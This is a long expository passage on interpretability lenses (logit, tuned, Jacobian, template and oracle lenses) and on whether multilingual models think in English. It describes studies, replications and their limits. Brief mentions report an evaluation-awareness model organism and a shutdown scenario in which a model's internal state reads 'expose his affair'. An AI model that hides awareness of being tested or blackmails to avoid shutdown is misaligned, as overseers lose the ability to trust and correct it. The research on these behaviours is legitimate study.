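The model seems to rely on many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule can be wrong because it doesn't check who owns the disc on D4. Other neurons would have to correct such mistakes.

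To look for more rules, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether D1 is "yours". For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation. They then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern was present. The same drop occurred in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern made the move legal.

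The ablations support the claim that the model uses these rules in its computation, but only a small share of them caused large drops, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute too. More than half the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a simple tree this well, and Singh and colleagues cite other work on circuits that track flipped discs without following such rules. Singh and colleagues gave their trees only the mine, yours and empty labels, the latest move and the discs it flipped, so the trees can't provide independent evidence that these labels are better than black and white.

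## The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The Othello probes depended on labels that researchers chose in advance. A lens avoids that choice by using the model's whole vocabulary as its labels. But the model normally applies $W_U$ to the final hidden state, so researchers still have to decide how to apply it to a state from the middle of the network. Three common methods can produce different word lists for the same state.

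All three lenses have the same form:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

They differ only in the matrix $M_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$:

| Lens | $M_\ell$ | $b_\ell$ | What the word list estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | the identity | 0 | what the model would say if it stopped at this layer |
| Tuned lens | a trained matrix $A_\ell$ | a trained vector | what the model will finally say at this position |
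| Jacobian lens | an average derivative $J_\ell$ | 0 | what this state disposes the model to say, now or later |

### Where the logit lens fails

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that GPT-2's word lists converged fairly steadily on its final prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the method ignores. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the hidden state, the model's actual logits are

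$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big).$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. This is a poor approximation if those layers add roughly the same large vector to every state, because the trained model's output will depend on that vector.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible next one. Tied embeddings may contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also has them and the logit lens works reasonably well there.

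The logit lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many positions and compared them with the model's own average probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. So when a token rises in the logit lens's ranking from layer to layer, the model hasn't necessarily become more confident in it. The lens may have given that token too little probability in the earlier layers.

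### Training a map to match the output

The tuned lens corrects for both the missing vector and the change of coordinates between layers. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{final output}\,\|\,\text{lens output})\big].$$

Training the tuned lens leaves the model's weights, including $W_U$, fixed. Training starts from the identity, so the lens is initially the same as the logit lens, and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The lens is trained to match the model's own predictions rather than the correct next tokens, so training does not push it to learn facts that the model lacks.

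The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and with far less bias. In a causal test, removing the directions that most influenced the tuned lens also tended to change the model's own output a lot. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked on Vicuna, a chat model made from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra error.

But a lens can predict the output better without describing the state better. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), examined a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's matrix was close to the identity, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector $b_\ell$. This vector is the same for every text, so the better predictions in those layers reveal very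 little about the text the model is reading.

### Averaging derivatives

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as an alternative. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of a final hidden state per small change in one coordinate of an earlier state. The J-lens averages these tables:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

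Position $t$ is where the researcher makes the small change, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. Fitting the lens requires no training. Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, computed the derivatives by backpropagation from the final state, and averaged them. Each vocabulary entry $i$ has its own direction at layer $\ell$, the J-lens vector $J_\ell^\top u_i$, and the entry's score is roughly the inner product of this vector with the hidden state.

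A Jacobian lens fitted on as few as ten sequences beat the other two lenses on the researchers' tests, and the choice between mean and median hardly mattered. All the sequences came from text resembling the model's training data, so these checks don't measure how much the language of the fitting text matters.

A small example shows how a trained map and an average derivative can disagree. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate $h$, which is $-1$ or $+1$ equally often, and the later layers turn it into

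$$f(h) = \tanh(5h).$$

This function works almost like a switch. Its output is close to $-1$ for one input value and $+1$ for the other, so the best straight line through the two points has a slope of almost exactly 1. But the curve is nearly flat at both points, so the average derivative is only 0.0009. A map fitted to the output captures the change between the two values, but the average derivative misses it because it measures only the effect of small changes around each point.

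This helps explain why the tuned lens might show the model's conclusion early while the J-lens stays closer to the current state. It also shows that the J-lens can miss a large effect.

The two methods don't always disagree, though. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a result called Stein's lemma to show that if hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average derivative equals the best linear fit:

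$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

In the example, a normally distributed $h$ with variance 1 would give a slope of about 0.79 by either method. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real hidden states are far from normally distributed, with a few coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In Yan and colleagues' own measurements on Qwen3-8B, the approximation gets worse the further a layer is from the output. So the J-lens's use of derivatives, where the tuned lens uses correlations, isn't enough to make it causal. How much the two lenses differ depends on how the hidden states are distributed and how nonlinear the later layers are.

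### Finding a step the model doesn't state

The J-lens's main advantage appears in questions with a hidden intermediate step. To name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a model has to get from the question to Mars and from Mars to red. On a prompt of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues found the following sequences in Sonnet 4.5, with layers renumbered from 0 to 100:

| Lens | Top tokens as the layers progress |
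|---|---|
| Logit lens | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then Mars, then red |
| Tuned lens | red from layer 38 onwards |
| J-lens | color, then Mars, then red |

The tuned lens correctly predicts the model's output, "red". But someone who used only this lens might conclude that the model had the answer by layer 38 and never represented Mars. "Mars" did appear in the tuned lens's list at some layers, but below other candidates for the output.

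The researchers then collected six sets of prompts where they knew which single-token concept the model had to work out on the way to its output. The sets included rhymes, misspelled words, arithmetic and questions in other languages. Of the three lenses, the J-lens ranked the hidden concept highest in all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and large for the other four sets. On the two-step questions, erasing the J-lens vector for the hidden concept also changed the output about twice as much as erasing the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses.

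The test suits the J-lens better than the tuned lens because the target was, by design, never the model's next token, which is what the tuned lens learns to predict. In the rhyming prompts, for instance, the researchers read the state at a line break, where the next token does not reveal the planned rhyme. When they instead measured how well each lens predicted the next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

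### Swapping one concept for another

Interventions provide stronger evidence that the J-lens vectors matter to the model. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They exchanged the amounts of two J-lens vectors in the hidden state, one for the model's choice and one for a replacement. If the vector for "Soccer" were (1, 0, 0) and the one for "Rugby" were (0, 1, 0), a hidden state of (3, 1, 5) would become (1, 3, 5). For real vectors, which aren't perpendicular, the swap is

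$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the two vectors, $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$. After the swap, the replacement was among the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials.

The researchers also made concept vectors without the J-lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into two parts: the best positively weighted combination of 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-lens part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. But when they scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swap, the J-lens part put the replacement in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

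This result is less surprising given how J-lens vectors are built. They are the directions that tend to make the model say particular words, and the test was whether the model would say a particular word. A concept's remainder could still matter for other things the model does with the concept.

The two-step questions are a better test because the researchers swap a word that isn't the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

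Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the vector for "spider" doesn't simply contain a little of the vector for "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. The remainder mattered more here than in the naming task. With concept vectors made from the two-step questions, the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials and the remainder in 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates fixed, so most of its effect seems to pass through those coordinates in later layers.

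Success also varied by type of concept. Swapping one country for another worked in 42 of 48 trials, across questions about capitals, languages and other facts. Swapping number words worked in none of 48, though some swaps succeeded when the researchers doubled their strength. Sonnet 4.5 may handle small numbers in some other way, or the vectors for number tokens may not match its working representation of numbers. The second explanation would fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that smaller models represent a number as a helix with several periodic parts.

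### What the average favours

The J-lens uses an average of many Jacobians, which may not resemble any one of them. Suppose direction A raises a word's score by 1 in every context, while direction B raises it by 3 in half of them and lowers it by 3 in the other half. B's effect in any given context is three times as large as A's, but it averages to zero, so the J-lens would detect only A.

Ostrow and colleagues turn this into a general formula. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

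$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). The lens therefore favours information such as a document's topic, which affects many tokens in similar ways, over constantly changing information such as the type of the next word. In four open models, the leading directions of the J-lens were more consistent than random directions or those from standard methods.

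The J-lens formula ignores how much hidden states vary along a direction in ordinary text, so a direction it ranks highly can account for nearly all of their variation or almost none of it. The small share of variance in the swap experiments is compatible with the formula, but it isn't evidence that the model keeps a small, special set of thoughts there.

The average also gives some positions much more weight than others. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs had most of the total effect. Many of these pairs were at the same or neighbouring positions, so "now or later" often means now or very soon. Using only the 10–20% of positions with the largest effects made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts.

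In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens gave mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them. *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers* supports the second explanation, at least in part. The R-lens changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network, for example by treating the number that normalisation divides by as a constant. This reduces the errors that build up over many layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not list it until layer 14.

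The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size. In nearly all models, erasing R-lens vectors also reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than erasing J-lens vectors did. However, the R-lens's altered derivatives no longer measure the exact effect of a small change to the hidden state, so its word lists need more support from such tests.

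### The replication on GPT-2

Anthropic's comparisons used its own models, which outsiders can't inspect. An independent replication on GPT-2 seemed to contradict them. It used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model went on to predict. In the smallest GPT-2, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. In the medium-sized one, it did better at 22 of 23 layers, and at the remaining layer the median ranks were nearly equal, at 220 and 221.

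The first fit used only 30 sequences, compared with Gurnee and colleagues' 1,000. But a second fit with 150 changed very little, and ten had been enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor results. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence, where GPT-2 has some extremely large hidden states, improved the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but it still did worse at every layer.

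Token frequency complicates the comparison. The bias in GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed amount to each token's score in both lenses. In the replication, this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. A lens can therefore do fairly well by listing common tokens, whatever the hidden state contains. Removing the bias worsened the logit lens's median rank in the earliest layer from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better, but the J-lens's rank was then far worse than the 25,000 or so that a random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give.

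The same problem produced a false success. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$, the J-lens did better at 7 of 11 layers. But its top token across all 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

The main result is consistent with that of Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. They claimed that the J-lens is better at finding concepts that the model uses but doesn't output, which the replication didn't test. GPT-2 is also the model on which nostalgebraist developed the logit lens, and it may be too small to work through many two-step questions.

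The replication's second test, which is harder to dismiss, scored both lenses on the tokens one to five positions later, and the J-lens again did worse. In the small model, it was 8 to 9 nats worse at every distance, where 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In the medium model, the gap was smaller, growing from 5.0 nats at the next position to 7.3 at the fifth. If the J-lens shows what a state disposes a model to say later, one would expect it to do better. But most upcoming tokens in ordinary text are words like "the", which few people would call a concept the model has in mind. The result does rule out treating the J-lens's scores as a forecast of the next few tokens. To test the original claim, one would have to select questions that GPT-2 can answer and that involve hidden steps, then look for those steps with both lenses.

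### Results on other open models

The evidence from larger open models is more favourable to the J-lens, though not all of it is strong. An outside team fitted the lens to Qwen3.6-27B with only 25 prompts and reproduced several of Anthropic's experiments. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for information that the Italian model Minerva-7B had but did not state. The J-lens detected it more often than the logit lens in every range of layers. But in the main comparison, the two lenses disagreed on only four prompts. The J-lens did better on all four, but two equally good lenses would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight.

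The choice of lens sometimes makes very little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, found no significant change when it replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in one of its layer-by-layer analyses, but the test used only 100 prompts and one training run.

The words that researchers look for can matter as much as the lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens to predict whether a specially trained model would produce a marker associated with recognising a test. With Anthropic's readout, the median score over four sets of prompts was 0.531, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a longer word list and a score based on the difference between groups of words, the median was 0.717. The model, the lens and the position in the text were the same, so a researcher who used only the first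 readout could easily have concluded that the J-lens held no useful signal.

### Concepts without a token of their own

All three lenses end with $W_U$, so they can list only single tokens. "Empowers" is not a single token in GPT-2, so none of them can list it for that model. Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries that a reader has to put together. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black", which could also be the start of "blackboard".

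A model's vocabulary affects what a lens can reveal. Qwen's tokenizer has single entries for some whole Chinese phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what does it mean"). Researchers working with Qwen3.6-27B found that such entries ranked highly at ambiguous sentences, for example after a line that might or might not be poetry. Pushing the hidden states away from the directions for these entries also seemed to make the model worse at working out the context, though they call this result preliminary. An English-language model might represent the same thing, but the J-lens could not list it without a token for it.

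A common workaround is to look for pieces of a name. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies models that give in to a majority, takes the first token of each main word in a name and uses whichever ranks best. It excludes tokens shared by two of the names being compared. A name with more main words still has more chances of a good rank.

To avoid such guesswork, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word without using it. They then averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages to get $\mu_w$ and computed

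$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a linear classifier's direction for telling contexts where the model is about to say $w$ from the rest. The inverse covariance plays much the same part as in Park and colleagues' causal inner product, but it comes from hidden states instead of the rows of $W_U$.

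The template lens listed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not. On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens got much worse as the hidden concept's name grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about the same.

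Since a template is fitted to the model's upcoming word, it shares some of the tuned lens's faults. It sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, and a few words appear in its lists almost regardless of the text. Researchers also have to choose the words in advance and run the model a few hundred times for each one.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids the fixed list. Its Concept Lens takes the J-lens's top tokens, such as "black", and prompts the model itself to complete them into concepts that fit the original prompt, such as "black hole". It then makes a vector for each candidate by running the model on a neutral sentence containing it, and ranks the candidates by how well their vectors match the original hidden state.

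The researchers tested this on 2,400 questions in each of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The concept ranked in the top ten in 36.6% of cases when the method started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures occurred because the model's candidates didn't include the right concept. When the researchers added it, it ranked in the top ten in 80–99% of cases.

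In one check, similar to the re-splitting experiments with "cats", they split single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They then made a vector from the pieces and found the closest of 500 J-lens vectors. The right word came first at least 98% of the time, compared with at most 67% when they averaged the vectors of the two pieces. A sum or an average also can't represent order, since it gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector.

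However, only the ranking is evidence about the hidden state. The proposal step uses the text of the prompt, so a candidate may be on the list because the model can infer it from the question.

### A model that repeats its layers

In an ordinary transformer, the lenses usually agree by the last few layers. They can disagree badly in Huginn-3.5B, which has a less common design. It passes text through two opening blocks, then repeatedly through the same four blocks (R1 to R4), and finally through two closing blocks called the coda. This design is meant to let the model reason by repeating layers instead of writing out its steps.

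Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, ran it with 16 repeats on arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) * 2. They read each hidden state $s$ in two ways. One was the logit lens. The other, the coda lens, first passes the state through the coda $C$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(C(\mathrm{norm}(s)))\big).$$

For 100 questions, they counted how many of the top five tokens could begin a number. The table gives their results for two of the blocks, with an example list for each:

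| Block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | a large share of number tokens (5, 3, 1, answer, None) | virtually none (answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa) |
| R4 | almost none (inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse) | nearly all (6, 5, 1, 7, 2) |

From R1 to R4, the share of number tokens falls sharply under the logit lens and rises to almost 100% under the coda lens. Someone using only the logit lens might conclude that the model works with numbers in R1 and drops them by R4, while someone using only the coda lens would conclude the reverse.

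The architecture explains much of this. When Huginn runs normally, the coda always receives the output of R4. The model can also stop after fewer repeats, and the coda lens at R4 gives exactly the prediction it would then make. The logit lens at R4 skips two blocks that the model needs to turn that output into words, so the coda lens is the better guide there. At R1, the coda lens gives the coda a kind of state that it never receives in normal use, and there is no similar argument for either lens. Digits in a word list also needn't mean that the model is calculating. It might only be predicting that the answer is a number, and it got just 19% of these questions right.

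Lu and colleagues tested whether Huginn works through intermediate results on 67 questions that it answered correctly. They used the logit lens at R3 and the coda lens at R4, where each gave sensible lists of tokens. If the model computed 2 * 3 + 1 in steps, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7. Instead, both rose quickly together, apart from an unexplained reversal around the sixth repeat. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but did not rule it out. They were right to be cautious, because a lens that shows what the model would answer now, as the coda lens does, may miss an intermediate result just as the tuned lens missed Mars. A Jacobian lens fitted separately to each of the four blocks would be a fairer test.

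Lenses work on some models that reason in hidden states. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small three-layer model called CODI, which computes six "thought" vectors before it answers. On two-step arithmetic, the logit lens gave the intermediate result an average probability of 36–71% across the six vectors, and linear probes found it with near certainty. Activation patching confirmed that the model uses this result, but only early on. After corrupting one of the inputs, they found that copying in a correct state at the first thought vector restored accuracy to around 80%, while copying one in at the later vectors restored nothing. The lens correctly identified what the later vectors contained, but could not show that changing them one at a time would make no difference.

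### Readouts that produce sentences

Other methods replace the word list with free text. Patchscopes, which Kaplan and colleagues used to recover split words, can also have the model describe an inserted hidden state. LatentQA, as Barez and colleagues explain, fine-tunes a language model to produce such descriptions. Free text can express relations that a list can't, such as how "spider", "legs" and "eight" belong together.

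Their weakness is that a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything. Gong and colleagues point to earlier work in which familiar word associations overrode what the inserted state contained. If the state represents an unusual fact, the model may describe a more common one instead.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes a hidden state in words, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. This adds a check on the description, since an uninformative one should lead to a poor reconstruction. But the two models are trained together, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that the second can learn to use false statements as long as the first makes them consistently.

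Gurnee and colleagues' version, the oracle lens, trains the second model first and then freezes it. It must also rebuild the state as a sum of template vectors. This leaves less room for invention, but after whitening, the phrases explain on average only 31% of the variance in the states. In a test where a model's input revealed that someone planned to shut it down, the oracle lens gave phrases such as "expose his affair and" at a point where the J-lens gave only "black".

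A readout that produces fluent text can perform worse than the J-lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also tested an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about hidden states. On prompts from real chat conversations, the oracle scored 0.562, barely above chance. On the same prompts, the J-lens scored 0.821 with the longer word list and 0.676 with Anthropic's readout.

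## Whether multilingual models think in English

A lens returns tokens, and most tokens belong to a particular language. When a model reads French and writes Chinese, researchers can check which language a lens decodes from its middle layers. In several well-known models, that language is mostly English, which is the main evidence for the popular claim that these models think in English.

The claim that multilingual models think in English can mean several things. It may mean only that a lens can decode English tokens from the hidden states. It may mean that the model represents a concept in much the same way whatever language the text is in. It may also mean that the model computes in English, translating its input into English at the start and its answer out of English at the end. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

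### From *fleur* to 花

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as *fleur* ("flower"), which is 花 in Chinese. The final layer ranked 花 first, but middle layers ranked "flower" first, although the prompt contained no English. Meta had trained Llama-2 on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, which still came to about 2.6 billion Chinese tokens.

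Many tokens don't identify a language. For example, "an" occurs in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. This gave them 139 words for which they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation directly from the logit lens. They had the model translate words, repeat a Chinese word, and fill in a missing Chinese word. They also ran the tasks in German, French and Russian.

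On the translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end. This happened in all three sizes of Llama-2. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

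For translation into Chinese, the largest model went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's output | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

The highest possible entropy over 32,000 vocabulary entries is about 15 bits, so the lens's output in the first phase was close to a random guess. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens, which would tend to hide an English stage just as it hid Mars behind "red".

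### A concept space closer to English

Token energy measures how much of a hidden state lies in directions that affect the logits. It compares the state's squared cosine similarity to the rows of $W_U$ with the rows' similarity to one another:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_i\,\cos^2(u_i, h)}{\mathrm{mean}_{i,j}\,\cos^2(u_i, u_j)}.$$

Token energy, like any cosine, depends on the choice of coordinates. But a low value in the middle layers suggests that most of the state has little to do with the next token, English or otherwise, and the logit lens can't detect that part of the state.

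Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that Llama-2's middle layers work in a concept space rather than translating into English. They suggest that the concepts lie closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much more English.

A toy example shows how this could produce the same lens readings. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents language, with English negative and Chinese positive, and the second represents the concept of a flower. The row for "flower" is (−0.6, 0.8) and the row for 花 is (0.8, 0.6), so the English row has the larger concept component.

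| Hidden state | Logit of "flower" | Logit of 花 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10), concept only | 8 | 6 |
| (5, 10), after a later layer adds Chinese | 5 | 10 |

In the first row, the lens makes "flower" about seven times as probable as 花, even though the state's language coordinate is zero. The model then predicts 花 without ever representing an English word. The lens readings alone can't rule out that Llama-2 works this way, though the example doesn't show that it does.

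Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the stronger conclusion that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens's output. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" for *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English for *du* or *le*. Across the sentences, English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya-23 they rarely appeared for function words.

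The share also varied by model. For Mandarin it was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. These results extend Wendler and colleagues' finding from single words to ordinary sentences. But the measure only detects whether an English word appears. It doesn't test whether the model's output depends on that word, so it can't distinguish an English processing stage from a concept space that lies near English.

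### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If English tokens appear because English dominates the training data, other mixtures should give other results. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, compared Llama-2 with models that developers had trained largely on Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. One of their prompts asked for a translation of the French *préparation* into Chinese, where the expected answer was 准备:

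| Model | Training data | Tokens in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English | ␣prepar |
| Swallow | Llama-2 with further training, 90% of it in Japanese | ␣prepar and the Japanese 準備 |
| LLM-jp-3 | about 46% English and 49% Japanese, from the start | 準備 |

When translating from French to Chinese, LLM-jp-3 produced Japanese tokens as an intermediate step. Japanese was generally more prominent when the source or target language resembled it, as Chinese does.

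When the models filled in missing words in the language they specialised in, those trained on a balanced mixture of languages from the start mostly decoded to that language, while most of those with further training still decoded mainly to English. The French model Lucie sometimes favoured English, but Zhong and colleagues suspect this was because some of the English test words are also French words.

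*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 gave noticeable probability to several languages, including Japanese, while translating from English to Chinese. English had the highest probability, but it was also the source language, so this result is weak evidence that the model detours through English. On the same task, most layers of a Llama model adapted to Chinese decoded to Chinese.

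*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of the models' written reasoning. Qwen-3 shifted to English earlier than two models adapted to Japanese. The lens output may partly reflect the language in which each model is about to write its reasoning. The paper treats the lens results as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

### Words, characters and bytes

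A lens can favour English simply because of how the tokenizer splits each language. Common English words are often single tokens, so one probability can cover a whole word. When a tokenizer has no entry for a Chinese character, it splits the character into bytes. In Zhong and colleagues' example, 准 begins with the byte token 0xE5, which also begins 4,095 other characters.

This can distort the comparison in either direction. A researcher who looks only for whole words will miss cases where the model is about to write 准 in bytes, while counting 0xE5 as the answer will also include thousands of unrelated characters that start with the same byte.

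Researchers have tried several corrections:

- **Choosing words with one token in both languages.** Wendler and colleagues' Chinese test does this, so the number of tokens per word can't explain its English stage. The drawback is that 139 words, mostly nouns, are a narrow sample of Chinese.
- **Adding up all the tokens that could begin the word.** Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, also include synonyms, so *magasin*, *boutique* and *commerce* all count as French for "shop". They remove any token that could begin an answer in more than one of the sets they compare. A language with more listed synonyms still has more chances to score.
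- **Scoring the whole word.** Zhong and colleagues find the lens probability of the first token, feed the correct token into the model, find the probability of the second, and multiply. This identifies the word, but it penalises long sequences. If the lens gives each correct token a probability of 50%, a one-token word scores 50% and a three-token word 12.5%.

Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization also affects the model itself, which may take less of a detour through English when the target language has its own tokens. In the repetition task, the English stage was weakest for Chinese, where every test word was a single token. Only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens, and in these languages English rose first. The languages also differ in script and in their share of the training data, so this evidence is only suggestive. Comparing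 one-token and multi-token words within the same language would be a better test.

Correcting for tokens still leaves the choice of readout. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three readouts on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. Two were the logit lens and the tuned lens. The third ignores the vocabulary. At each layer, it fits one bell-shaped cloud of points (a Gaussian) to the hidden states from each language's texts, then asks which cloud a new state most likely belongs to:

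$$q(\ell) = \frac{\pi_\ell\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_\ell,\Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{m}\pi_m\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)}.$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ are the mean and covariance for language $\ell$, and $\pi_\ell$ is its weight.

On exam questions in many languages, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the other two readouts did, which favoured the language of the task. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In the most multilingual models, such as Apertus, the logit lens and the Gaussian readout gave more similar results, and both gave little probability to English.

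The Gaussian readout doesn't rule out that the model thinks in English, though. It learns from states labelled by the language of the input, so it can succeed by detecting any trace of the input, such as its script. A model that translated everything into English could retain such a trace. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that these methods measure different things and that none directly reveals a single internal language.

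### The language of the fitting text

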